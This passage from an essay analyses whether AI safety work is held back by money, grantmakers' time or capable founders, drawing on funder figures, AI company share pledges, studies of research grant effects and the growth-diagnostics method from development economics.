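| Too few promising applications | Staff have time, but little worth reading arrives | Little, until somebody starts a project |
| Restrictions on use | One pot runs dry while another stays full | A lot, if it came without the restriction |
| The money is only a pledge | Recipients are ready, but no cash arrives | A lot, if it came in cash |

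A funding bar is the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will make a grant. If the funder is saving for next year, a sensible bar equals (1 + r) × E[λ₂], the expected value of keeping the dollar. The shadow price of unspent money then equals the bar, so it may be high.

A shortage of staff can make the shadow price of money much lower. Suppose a funder has $300 million and ten grantmakers, who can each assess 20 grants a year, typically of $1 million. The funder will spend $200 million and have $100 million left. Another grantmaker would let it spend another $20 million, while another dollar would add nothing this year. The funder could also spend all its money by raising the typical grant to $1.5 million, so the value of an extra dollar depends on how well grantees could use larger grants.

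### Coefficient's money and its staff

Funders' announcements mix figures for pledged, committed and disbursed money. Pledged money is what somebody intends to give, committed money is what a funder has approved for a particular recipient, and disbursed money is what has reached the recipient's account.

Coefficient's figures are commitments, and some of the money will take years to reach its recipients. Epoch AI's $68 million grant, for example, covers three years. Coefficient committed $351 million to AI safety in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024, and in September 2026 it was on track for over $1 billion that year. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These totals exclude biosecurity, to which it committed another $65 million in 2025 and over $150 million in the first part of 2026.

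Coefficient Giving named staff time as its main limit even as its commitments tripled in a year. *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a recruitment page that has since closed, said "our biggest constraint is people, not funding". Both can be true if Coefficient found ways to move more money per hour of work, as the example of the ten grantmakers suggests it should. The public record supports this. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient's database listed 232 grants worth $409 million for 2025 and 88 worth $287 million so far for 2026. The average grant rose from $1.8 million to $3.3 million, and the 2026 figure leaves out Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution. Coefficient also approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation.

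Hiring seems to have helped as well. Coefficient Giving reported that its technical safety team made $40 million in grants in one year and expected to make more than $130 million in the next. The team roughly tripled in size over about the same period, and Coefficient's impression was that each dollar did almost as much good as before. If money had been the limit, the new staff would have had no extra money to give away, and if good projects had been the limit, the value per dollar should have dropped. But Coefficient chose to expand the team and its budget together, so the figures can't show how much of the growth came from the new staff.

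Hazell, who worked there until early 2026, regularly saw promising proposals wait in a queue or fail because nobody had time to assess them. Of the signs in the table above, this one points most clearly to a staff shortage. Muehlhauser described the same problem when he said that money sits in an account for another year when a post goes unfilled.

Scott Alexander found this hard to believe. In the discussion of Muehlhauser's appeal, he named five established organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could use an extra $10 million well. He argued that giving more to a group Coefficient already knows should take very little staff time. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which uses part-time evaluators and distributes millions after a month or two of work. He reasoned that Coefficient could copy this approach if it works, and that the SFF should stop using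 it if it doesn't.

Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can have a funding gap because it wants to depend less on Coefficient, because its extra projects are below Coefficient's bar, or because Coefficient hasn't had time to look at its new plans. He also expected new staff to spend much of their time deciding which organisations should exist and finding people to found them, which takes far longer per dollar granted than answering applications.

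This reply narrows the claim. Coefficient Giving is short of staff for a particular kind of grantmaking, and it could spend more on established groups if it accepted grants that do less good per dollar. It wrote in September that it would keep turning down even good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. An extra dollar is therefore worth something to Coefficient, but probably less than the grants more staff would let it make.

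*Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* gives a different reason for the gaps. It says that most useful activities have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders don't receive promising applications. Since September 2026 Coefficient has invited founders to apply through a programme called Project Tailwind, offering from $200,000 to over $200 million. If strong applications arrive and then wait for months, staff time is the tighter limit, whereas founders are scarcer if Coefficient reads everything quickly and funds little. Coefficient's careers page listed no open roles in mid-October, which suggests that it had filled its posts or had no managers free to take on more people.

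### The other funders

The table below uses the bulletin's figures for 1 November 2026. The last column shows how little of the expected total has been paid.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($m) | Expected in 2026 ($m) | Staff | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 75 | Its plan for the year |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 3 | Bulletin's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 18 | Target since removed from its website |
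| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 11 | Upper limit |
| Astralis Foundation | not known | 100 | 12 | Target |
| SFF | 35 | 64 | 10 | Grants recommended in its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 2 | Expected total of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | 1 | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 2 | Bulletin's estimate |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 | 6 | Mostly estimates |

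The 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion, more than three times the 2025 total, though it counts some money twice. For example, some of the SFF's donors also give through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors share a panel of evaluators. Coefficient's 2025 figure is higher than the $351 million it reported because the bulletin added up two of Coefficient's funds, which cover a slightly different set of grants.

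Part-time evaluators directed more money than planned. The SFF expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million in its main round, but its twelve evaluators recommended $63 million. Lightcone Commons expected $15 million to $25 million for its first round and now expects about $45 million. So a shortage of full-time grantmakers doesn't have to leave money unspent if donors accept a lighter assessment. It is unknown whether these grants do as much good as Coefficient's. The SFF's process also caused confusion and delays, and the SFF later withdrew one recommendation after objecting to the recipient's public statements.

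The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, shows that a fund can have unspent money while applicants wait. It gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but $1.2 million in 2025, and closed in August 2026 with about $3.7 million left. *Closing the LTFF* explains that its managers, most of whom had other jobs in AI safety, had found better uses for their time. Some of the grants they liked most went to individuals, companies or work close to politics, which created legal risks for the charity that housed the fund.

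About $2.8 million of the balance is going to existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head and is looking for more money. Money that sat unused in the old fund may therefore be useful elsewhere within months. The unspent balance was a sign of how valuable the managers' time was, but it was little help in judging whether small projects needed money.

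The manager who wrote the announcement doubts that a shortage of assessment time is the main obstacle to spending billions well. He thinks the field needs to get better at noticing important ideas that others have missed, and that full-time grantmaking is a poor way to develop that skill. If he is right, hiring more grantmakers would increase spending without necessarily making the money more useful.

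### Pledges from AI companies

The largest sums in AI philanthropy are still far from reaching any research organisation. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation held OpenAI equity and share rights worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It has promised $25 billion for health research and for reducing the risks of AI, but Associated Press (2025) reported that the foundation had not said how quickly it would give the money away.

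By late September 2026 the Foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes, approved grant agreements worth over $750 million and paid out nearly $200 million. The $25 billion figure therefore overstates the money available by a factor of more than a hundred. The Foundation had named only three people who work on AI risks, and by November it had not published a list of the AI grants it was finalising in June.

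Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had completed its sale of shares to the public at $83 each. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, described three sources of donations that depend on those shares:

- Anthropic has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund. It has not announced when the fund will start to pay out.
- Employees have pledged shares that, with the company's matching gifts, were worth about $70 billion on the same day. Most shareholders may not be able to sell for up to 180 days.
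- The seven founders have pledged 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The company's filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders may have to wait up to a year to sell.

The estimated value of the first two fell by $12 billion in four days as the share price dropped. ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Even then, much of the money may go into donor-advised funds, accounts that donors can leave untouched indefinitely. Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety rather than to global health, animal welfare or other causes.

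These pledges can't pay anyone's salary today, so they aren't evidence that money is plentiful now. They matter through their effect on λ₂. If employees gave just 1% of that $70 billion to AI safety in 2027, it would add $700 million, more than a third of what the bulletin's funders expect to give in 2026. A funder with cash should therefore spend more now, while keeping some in reserve in case the share price falls or donors change their minds.

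### What happens when the money arrives

A more direct way to find out whether money is holding a field back is to add some and see what changes. Congress did this when it raised the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. The budget then stopped keeping up with inflation. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009), by Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen, found that the rapid rise and sudden slowdown caused serious problems in the market for researchers. Universities had expanded, so more scientists competed for grants after the boom than before it, and young scientists' careers remained as precarious as ever.

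The NIH has to commit nearly all of its budget within the year, so it would have had almost no idle money whether an extra dollar was worth a lot or very little. We therefore can't judge the value of extra funding from a lack of unspent money any more than from a surplus. Total spending wouldn't help either, since it doubles when the budget does. A useful test has to measure research and run long enough to include what happens when the budget stops growing.

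The doubling also shows a gap in the two-year model above, which assumed that this year's grants don't affect what money is worth next year. A grant that pays for a new laboratory or more staff adds people who will need money later, so spending now raises λ₂. The same could happen in AI safety. If organisations hire on the strength of $1 billion in commitments, but the expected donations from Anthropic's shareholders don't come, money could become the tightest limit within a few years, even if staff time is the tightest today.

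In *Do Firms Want to Borrow More?* (2014), Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo tested whether Indian companies were short of credit by looking at what they did with cheap loans. Wanting a cheap loan doesn't show that a company is short of credit, because any company would like to replace an expensive loan with a cheap one. But a company that could already borrow as much as it wanted at the market rate will use the cheap loan to pay off more expensive ones and produce about as much as before, while a company that was short of credit will expand.

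In 1998 India extended a rule requiring banks to lend to small firms to include somewhat larger ones, and in 2000 it reversed most of the change. Banerjee and Duflo compared the newly eligible firms with smaller ones that were already eligible. After the first change, the larger firms' borrowing and sales both rose, with no sign that the firms were merely replacing other loans. The pattern reversed after the second change. Banerjee and Duflo concluded that many of the firms had been severely short of credit and that extra capital earned them a very high return.

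The same reasoning applies to a research organisation with a budget of $5 million that receives an unexpected $1 million. The organisation was short of money if it hires researchers and buys compute that it could not otherwise have afforded, but not if it raises $1 million less from other donors and does the same work. If it spends the money on higher pay for the same people, something other than money limits its work. It might also save the $1 million for a bad year, so the funder would need to watch for longer than one budget cycle.

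Coefficient could run this test without using much staff time. It could choose 20 grantees by lottery from 40 that its staff already know well, and increase their grants by a quarter without further investigation. With so few organisations, only a large difference would be distinguishable from chance. But if those 20 did clearly more good work than the other 20 over the next two or three years, Alexander would have been right that money was scarce at established organisations while it was idle at their largest funder.

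## What grant rejections reveal

The lottery among Coefficient's grantees would take two or three years to produce an answer, but the proposals that funders have already turned down are evidence of what more money would do. A fund with one more dollar should spend it on the best use it has so far rejected, so the shadow price of its money is that use's value per dollar. The fund's rejection rate doesn't measure this.

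Suppose two funds each have $2 million and receive 100 proposals costing $100,000 apiece, so each accepts 20. At both funds, the 20th-best proposal would produce 10 units of output. The 21st would produce 9.5 units at the first fund but only 0.5 at the second. Both funds have a 20% success rate, but another $100,000 would produce 19 times as much output at the first. The second has almost run out of good proposals and would probably gain more from finding better applicants than from more money.

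If proposals differ in cost, the fund should rank them by value per dollar. The best use of money that the fund rejected may also be part of a proposal it accepted. If the fund cut a team's budget from $300,000 to $200,000, restoring the cut could do more than paying for the 21st proposal.

### Why success rates move

Suppose the first fund shortens its application form and receives another 100 proposals, all weak. Its success rate falls from 20% to 10%, but the 21st-best proposal is the same as before, so another $100,000 is worth just as much.

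Several such changes happened together at the NIH. According to NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026), the success rate for research project grants fell from 21.3% in 2023 to 18.5% in 2024 and 13.0% in 2025, even though funding for these grants rose by 3% in 2025. That year, applications rose by 12.9%, to 62,592, while new awards fell by 20.5%, to 8,161. About a third of the 2025 drop in the success rate therefore came from the extra applications and two-thirds from the fewer awards.

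Repeat submissions also lower the success rate, as they do for fellowships. The 2025 rate per application for R01s, NIH's standard research grant, was also 13.0%, but AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025* reports that 20% of established investigators who applied got one. *Peer Review, Program Officers and Science Funding* compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Each scientist gains by submitting more proposals, but if everyone does, they all spend more time writing and reviewing for the same pool of money.

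The success rate can fall even after funding rises. Berg (2026), in *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates*, found a correlation of −0.69 between the NIH's budget and its success rate since 1990. After the budget doubled between 1998 and 2003, the success rate fell from over 30% to about 20% within a couple of years, partly because applications grew fastest just after the budget stopped growing. Berg could account for most of the changes in the success rate by dividing the inflation-adjusted budget by the number of applications, a ratio that had a correlation of 0.89 with the success rate.

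The fall in awards in 2025 had another cause. The NIH used to pay for most projects one year at a time. The Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* reports that in 2025 it began to pay for more of them in full at the start. The NIH argues that this leaves more of each later budget free. The switch is expensive while it lasts, because the agency must pay for new projects in full while it still owes yearly payments on old ones.

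For example, a fund with $160 million a year might receive 200 applications a year and start 40 four-year projects, each costing $1 million a year. It then begins to pay for every new project up front.

| Year | Owed to older projects ($m) | New projects | Success rate | Projects running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 120 | 40 | 20% | 160 |
| 1 | 120 | 10 | 5% | 130 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 10% | 110 |
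| 3 | 40 | 30 | 15% | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 40 | 20% | 100 |
| 7 | 0 | 40 | 20% | 160 |

The fund's budget and applicants never change. But in year 1 its best rejected proposal ranks 11th instead of 41st, so another dollar is worth more, by an amount that depends on how much better the 11th proposal is than the 41st. In year 4 the success rate is back to normal, but the number of running projects is still at its lowest.

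The NIH switched only part of its spending to upfront payment. *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), a report from the Association of American Medical Colleges, estimates that grants paid up front made up 10% of new and renewed project grants in 2024, 25% in 2025 and 22% in 2026. The number of competitive awards, which includes some other types of grant, fell by 19% in 2025 and recovered in 2026 to 2% below its 2024 level. The NIH spent about $35 billion on outside grants in each of these years. Projects it had paid for in full in 2025 needed no renewal money in 2026, which may explain some of the recovery.

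Reviewers' scores give a better idea of what the agency turned down than success rates do. Joshua Jacobs, a biomedical engineer at Columbia University, told The Transmitter that he was still waiting to hear about a proposal with a 7 percent score (lower is better), which he thought the NIH would surely have funded in earlier years. Some NIH institutes publish a payline, the score at which they normally stop funding. A payline shows how far down the ranking an institute funded proposals, but not how much worse the next proposal was. Payline information for 2025 is also incomplete. The National Cancer Institute's *Number of RPG Awards* records that the institute withdrew its interim payline for R01s and set no official one.

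### The effort that goes into applying

The value of the best rejected proposal does not include the research time that applicants give up to compete. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) cites a survey in which academics at leading US universities spent 19% of their research time preparing grant proposals. In the paper's model, each researcher has an idea of a certain value and decides how much work to put into the proposal. Good ideas are easier to write up well, so a strong proposal is a sign of a good idea. But writing the proposal takes time from research, and the benefit of thinking the project through makes up for only part of that loss.

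The model is simplest if reviewers judge proposals perfectly. Everyone whose idea is good enough then writes an equally strong proposal, just strong enough that matching it wouldn't be worthwhile for people with worse ideas. For the researcher with the weakest funded idea, the research given up to write the proposal is worth as much as the grant, while researchers with better ideas lose less.

In Gross and Bergstrom's main example, ideas are worth between 0.25 and 1, and weak ones are common. If researchers care only about the science, the model's formulas give these results with perfect reviewers:

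| Share of ideas funded | Average value of a funded project | Research lost per funded project | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |

As money gets tighter, the funded projects get better, but the effort needed to win grows faster. When 15% of proposals are funded, the best rejected idea is worth about 0.71, but one more grant would add only about 0.26 to science. The extra winner would lose as much research by applying as the grant would produce, so all of the gain comes from the other applicants, who could spend slightly less time polishing their proposals. Where competition is fierce, judging by the best rejected proposal can therefore greatly overstate what another dollar would do.

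Gross and Bergstrom suggest a partial lottery. If 45% of proposals qualify and the funder picks a third of those by lot, the net gain per funded project is 0.28 instead of 0.18. The average funded project is weaker, but researchers put less work into their proposals. Imperfect reviewing also reduces waste, because polishing a proposal matters less when the result is partly luck. Waste increases if researchers also want grants for prestige or promotion, and a contest with few winners can then lose more science to proposal writing than the grants add.

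They did not take the model's numbers from data, and they knew of no study comparing the efficiency of contests and lotteries. The model also leaves out researchers who revise a rejected proposal and send it somewhere else. They do offer one suggestive case: when Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council halved the length of its application in 2014, researchers spent more time on their proposals. The model predicts this, since the size of the prize and the number of winners hadn't changed.

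Coefficient went from a first conversation to a $10 million grant in 12 days, which presumably took much less of the applicant's time than a typical grant contest. This matters most when the applicant could have spent that time supervising juniors.

### Applicants on either side of the cut-off

Comparing all winners with all losers would exaggerate what grants achieve, because the winners usually had better proposals. A regression discontinuity study avoids much of this problem by comparing applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. The difference in their later work is also roughly what one more grant would have added, which is what a funder wants to know.

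In *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, Howell (2019) used this method to study grants to small energy companies. Department officials ranked the companies in each competition without knowing how many awards there would be. A typical competition had 11 applicants and one or two winners. Howell compared companies on either side of the cut-off in competitions from 1995 to 2013, leaving out previous winners.

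A first-stage grant of up to $150,000 led to about 19% more employees and 15% more revenue than a company would otherwise have had. In Howell's 2014 draft of an earlier paper, the grant raised the chance of later attracting venture capital from 10% to 19%. The estimated effect on patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, was about 250% in the 2019 report, but the National Academies describe Howell's 2017 result as an increase of at least 30%.

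The officials' rankings didn't predict how the companies would do, so among the proposals they considered good enough to rank, the best rejected one was about as promising as any they accepted. Another first-stage grant would probably have achieved as much as the average one, even though the department turned down most applicants.

Winners could apply for a second grant of up to $1 million. Howell found that this grant had no significant effect on employment, revenue or wages, and a much smaller effect on patents per dollar than the first. She had too few applicants to use the cut-off method, so she compared winners with losers. That should have made the second grant look better than it was, so the weak result is fairly convincing. Money was apparently scarce in the first stage of the programme and much less so in the second. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell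 adds that almost 40% of first-stage winners never applied for the second grant.

Grants to established scientists seem to achieve less. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) studied applications for the NIH's standard research grant between 1980 and 2000. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. They suggested that scientists who fail to win an NIH grant find money elsewhere.

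If that is right, the comparison understates how much the grant helps science. Suppose a project produces ten papers with funding and two without. If rejected applicants never find other money, winners near the cut-off publish eight more papers than losers. If three-quarters of the losers find another funder, losers as a group publish eight papers on average, and the measured effect shrinks to two. But when the first funder pays for the project, it often saves the second funder a grant. If the second funder spends that money on an equally good project that had no other source, the field gains another six papers on average, for a total of eight. If the second funder is short of staff and leaves the money unspent, the field gains only two papers that year.

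This could explain much of the gap between the two studies, because a young company with an untested technology has fewer other sources of money than an established professor. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, found stronger effects for companies that had more difficulty raising money. But access to other money can't explain every weak result. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* compared successful and unsuccessful applicants for British awards, weighting them to make the two groups similar. The winners later had much more research income, but published no more papers and received no more citations. Either the additional money did little, or it paid for something that publication counts don't measure.

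### The Long-Term Future Fund's next dollar

In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed this year, published an unusually direct account of what more donations would pay for. Its managers ranked six months of applications by average score and added up the costs, starting with the highest-scoring application. They then blended real proposals into fictional ones to show what kinds of grants the fund would add at each level of funding.

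| Money for six months | An example of what the fund would add |
|---|---|
| $1 million | A year for a researcher with a machine learning PhD to study how language models work inside ($120,000) |
| $5 million | Nine months for a recent master's graduate to work on safety tests with a senior researcher ($75,000) |
| $7.5 million | A year for a computer scientist to change topic after an earlier grant produced little ($85,000) |
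| $10 million | A conference trip to present a paper that the managers did not find very useful ($2,000) |

This description is roughly a curve of marginal value. Between March 2022 and March 2023 the fund accepted 263 of 878 applications, or 30%, so money seemed fairly plentiful. Donations then fell while applications improved. On a scale from −5 to +5, the score needed for a grant rose from 2.0 before November 2022 to 2.5, and then to 2.9 in the summer of 2023. By then the fund was rejecting proposals it would have funded a few months earlier, which is good evidence that it was short of money.

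The scores don't measure how far a proposal fell short of the bar. A proposal that scores 2.9 isn't necessarily 16% better than one that scores 2.5, because the managers were mainly judging whether a proposal would clear the bar and took less care over scores far from it. The managers also assumed that more money would not attract better applications.

In 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published another disguised list, of proposals it had narrowly accepted or rejected. They included $6,000 for weekend work on replacing parts of a neural network with readable programs, $25,000 to finish a book on international AI law and $175,000 for three years of a PhD. The fund didn't mark which ones it had accepted, and a reader complained. If nobody can tell the accepted proposals from the rejected ones, the best rejected proposal is worth about as much as the worst accepted one, as at the first of the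 two imaginary funds.

In 2023, these rejections pointed to a shortage of money. A similar proposal that failed in early 2026 may have been just as good, but by then the fund had money left and its managers had better uses for their time, so the rejection pointed to a shortage of grantmakers' time instead.

### Drawing the value of each extra dollar

The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks its evaluators for more than a ranked list. In its S-process (the S stands for "simulation"), each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant to estimate how the value of an additional dollar changes as the applicant receives more money. The curve starts at the value of the first dollar and falls to zero where more money would be useless. Software then distributes a simulated budget in small amounts, giving each amount to the applicant for whom the evaluator values the next dollar most.

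Suppose an evaluator has $1.6 million and three applicants, and all the curves are straight lines.

| Applicant | Value of the first dollar | Amount at which more money is useless | Simulated grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | $1 million | $600,000 |
| B | 8 | $2 million | $1 million |
| C | 3 | $1 million | nothing |

The first dollars go to A. Once A has $200,000, its next dollar is worth 8, so B starts to receive money too. When the budget runs out, another dollar is worth 4 at either A or B. The shadow price is therefore 4, although C, the only rejected applicant, would have produced 3 with a dollar. C would receive money only if the budget passed $1.95 million. A fund that looked only at rejections would underestimate what more money could do, because the best use of another dollar is a larger grant to an applicant it already supports.

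When there are several evaluators, the software lets them take turns, and each one's next choice depends on what the others have already given. An applicant can therefore win a grant even if only one evaluator is enthusiastic. The evaluators discuss their disagreements and revise their curves before the final simulation. Donors can decide how much of their money each evaluator directs, and they make the final decision on the grants.

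The curves have no common unit. If one evaluator doubled every value, the grants would stay the same, so a last dollar worth 4 to one evaluator can't be compared with a last dollar worth 6 to another. Ratios are more useful. In the example, the last dollar is worth 40% as much as the first. If the budget grew by half, to $2.4 million, another dollar would still be worth about 2.3. A fund could publish such figures without revealing what anyone thought of a particular applicant.

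In 2026 the fund's evaluators recommended $63 million, more than twice the top of the planned range. That would make sense if the curves were still high when the planned budget ran out. The donors could also have had more to give.

### Recording why proposals fail

Most funders could learn much of this from their own records. For each rejection, staff could write down the smallest change that would have led to a grant.

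| Reason for rejection | What would have changed the decision | Input it points to |
|---|---|---|
| No money | A larger budget, with the same bar | Money |
| Below the bar | A better plan or a stronger team | Capable researchers and founders |
| No mentor or host | Someone to supervise the work, or an organisation to employ the applicant | Mentors or management |
| No time to assess | More hours from the funder's staff | Grantmakers' time |

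The categories can overlap. A fund that is short of money usually raises its bar, as the Long-Term Future Fund did, and then rejects proposals that would have passed the previous year. Staff should therefore assign reasons using a fixed bar, such as the one from two years earlier. If a proposal passes the old bar but not the new one, and the bar rose because of the budget, they should count it under "no money". Some calls offer more than money, such as the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which also gives researchers computing power and expert support. Its staff would need to record whether money, computing power or expert support ran out first.

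Counting rejections by reason isn't enough to show which input a fund most needs. Suppose a fund rejects 100 proposals of $100,000 each: 70 because they fall below the bar, 12 because nobody had time to read them, 10 for lack of money and 8 for lack of a mentor. The 70 may all be hopeless. Another $1 million would pay for the 10 good proposals rejected for lack of money. Another grantmaker could read the 12 unread ones, but if three turned out to be good, they would compete with those 10 for money the fund doesn't have. Hiring the grantmaker would then help only if some of the three were better than proposals the fund already planned to support. A fund with plenty of cash could support all three.

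Staff should record the reason for a rejection before they write to the applicant, because in the letter they may blame the budget to be kind. A year later, the funder could check which projects went ahead. If most of the "no money" projects found another funder, money was less scarce in the field than at that fund. If projects in the "no mentor" group found money but never started, that would be strong evidence that supervision was the limit.

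## Weighing the signals together: a diagnosis of AI safety

Rejection records can show what limits one fund. Across a whole field, wages, valuations, vacancies and budgets may each point to a different input, and somebody has to weigh them together. Economists who advise poor countries face the same problem. A country with bad roads, weak schools, expensive credit and corrupt officials could plausibly start with any of these problems. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) proposed a method for choosing which to fix first.

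### Choosing the reform with the largest direct effect

The method was a response to the Washington Consensus, a standard list of market reforms that had helped some countries and disappointed others. One reason for the mixed results is that reforms interact. Suppose a country has tariffs on both steel and cars, and the car tariff leads firms to make more cars than is good for the country. Cutting only the steel tariff makes steel cheaper, but it also makes cars more profitable, so firms make even more of them. If the harm from the extra cars outweighs the gain from cheaper steel, the country ends up worse off.

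In general,

gain from reducing distortion j = λ_j + side effects on other distortions

A distortion is anything, such as a tax or a market failure, that makes an activity worth more or less to the people who do it than to society. The direct gain, λ_j, is a Lagrange multiplier like the one for the mentor's hours. The side effects can be good or bad.

Removing every distortion at once would avoid the problem, but no government can list them all. Removing the largest distortion first may achieve very little. Rodrik (2013), in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, gives the example of a huge tax on the aircraft industry in a poor country. Hausmann and colleagues therefore recommend the reform with the largest λ, since side effects are less likely to cancel a large direct gain.

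A research funder can't trace every side effect. If a mentor becomes a grantmaker, the direct gain is the value of the grants they make, and the side effects include the supervision their juniors lose.

An analyst looks for the large λ by working down a tree of questions, starting with why firms invest so little. Returns may be low, firms may be unable to keep them, or finance may cost too much. High interest rates with little investment suggest a shortage of savings, while low rates suggest that few projects look worthwhile. Rodrik warns that the wrong remedy can do harm. Encouraging firms to invest when savings are short pushes interest rates higher, much as extra salary money pushes up pay in a field that is short of mentors.

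### Four tests for a binding constraint

*Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) explains how to make such a diagnosis persuasive. The approach includes four tests, which *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) illustrates with cases from several countries.

The first test is whether the input has a high shadow price. In Panama in 2010, foreign workers earned 47% more than Panamanians with similar schooling and experience. Employers probably would not have paid this much if they could have found the same skills locally.

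The second signal is whether output changes when the supply of the input changes. Ghana doubled its workers' average schooling between about 1965 and 2010, but income per head stagnated, so a lack of schooling was probably not what held the country back. Thailand's schooling rose more slowly, and its economy grew rapidly. This fits the idea that schooling had been holding Thailand back, although Japanese companies were also moving factories there at the time.

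The third signal is whether people try to get around the constraint. Firms that can't hire skilled workers may train their own. In Ecuador in 2017, 74% of firms offered training, but fewer than 5% of them called poorly educated workers a major obstacle. In Chile in 2010, 58% of firms offered training, yet 22% named poorly educated workers as their biggest obstacle. A workaround is better evidence of a shortage when the people using it also complain about the shortage.

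The fourth test is to see which activities do best. An observer who finds many camels and no hippos can infer that water is scarce. In South Africa, the industries that export most tend to need fewer skilled workers and more capital, which suggests a shortage of skills. But the apartheid government subsidised capital for decades, which may explain part of the pattern.

No single test is decisive. Lippolis (2022) explains in *Diagnostics for Industrialisation* that the method is Bayesian, because each result changes the probability that a constraint binds. Suppose an analyst gives an input a one-in-four chance of being the binding constraint, and a test comes out positive for 80% of binding inputs and 40% of others. A positive result raises the probability to 40%. A second positive result of the same strength raises it to 57%, but only if the two tests are independent. Tests in AI safety often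 aren't independent. A funder that believes its staff are overstretched will say so in public and also simplify its procedures, so the first and third tests may both reflect the same belief.

### Why schooling was not the main constraint in Chiapas

Chiapas is Mexico's poorest state. Excluding oil, its income per head fell from 46% of the national average in 2003 to 40% in 2013. In *The Low-Productivity Trap*, Hausmann, Espinoza and Santos (2015) used growth diagnostics to find out why.

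Schooling was an obvious candidate for the input holding Chiapas back. The average worker there had 7.2 years of it, compared with 9.4 in the rest of Mexico. Each extra year raised a worker's pay by 11.4%, the highest return in the country, so schooling passed the price test.

But the average worker elsewhere earned 83% more than in Chiapas, and would still have earned 41% more if workers in Chiapas had had as much schooling. The high return in Chiapas was a percentage of a low wage, so at average pay another year of schooling was worth roughly 280 pesos a month there and 430 elsewhere. The percentage shows that educated workers in Chiapas were scarce relative to uneducated ones, but not that they were scarce relative to everything else a business needs. Similarly, mentors in the nested model were much scarcer than juniors even when the field mainly needed compute.

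People who left Chiapas earned only 15% less than other Mexican migrants with about the same schooling, and the gap almost disappeared among the most educated. This suggests that something about the place made people less productive. But migrants differ from people who stay, and comparing them with other migrants removes only part of this bias. Chiapas had the lowest emigration rate in Mexico, so the few who left may have been unusually capable.

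The second test also counted against schooling as the constraint. The schooling gap between Chiapas and the rest of Mexico shrank from about three years among people born in the mid-1960s to about two among those born in the late 1980s. Yet Santos and Hani report that from 1990 to 2010, wages in Chiapas fell relative to those elsewhere, by 18% in manufacturing and 35% in agriculture.

Hausmann and colleagues also ruled out credit, roads and corruption as the main constraint. They concluded that Chiapas was in a trap. A modern factory can't open without several things at once, including trained workers, suitable land and transport, and nobody supplies these until there are factories to use them. Many villagers, for example, had no public transport to jobs in nearby cities, and too few people commuted to make a bus service pay.

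They proposed an industrial park near San Cristóbal, close to people who needed work, and public transport from the villages. One manufacturer, Arnecom-Yazaki, had already taught local people fairly modern production methods with only brief training. Schooling could still become the main constraint once Chiapas had more employers who needed educated workers.

### Objections to the method

Lippolis reviews the main published criticisms, including Aghion and Durlauf's objection that the method can't deal with an input for which both supply and demand are lacking. Educated labour in Chiapas is an example, since few people had much schooling and few employers could use educated workers. The Chiapas study did reach a diagnosis, but it had to describe several inputs that were missing together instead of looking for a single one. The small lab that needed both a computing cluster and an engineer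 had the same problem on a smaller scale.

Rodriguez asked why a government should remove one constraint completely when it could halve two. The method's inventors seem to accept his point in practice, because their own country reports often recommend several reforms. Dixit wanted researchers to work out how often each cause produces each symptom, as doctors do, and to use those probabilities instead of a decision tree. Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner agreed that this would be better in theory but kept the tree because it is easier to follow.

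Felipe and Usui (2008), in *Rethinking the Growth Diagnostics Approach*, warned that using growth diagnostics indiscriminately could lead to misguided conclusions. According to Lippolis, they criticised the assumption that growth always requires more investment, because a country may gain more in the short run by using its existing investment better. Similarly, a research field could gain by having the people it already has work on better projects.

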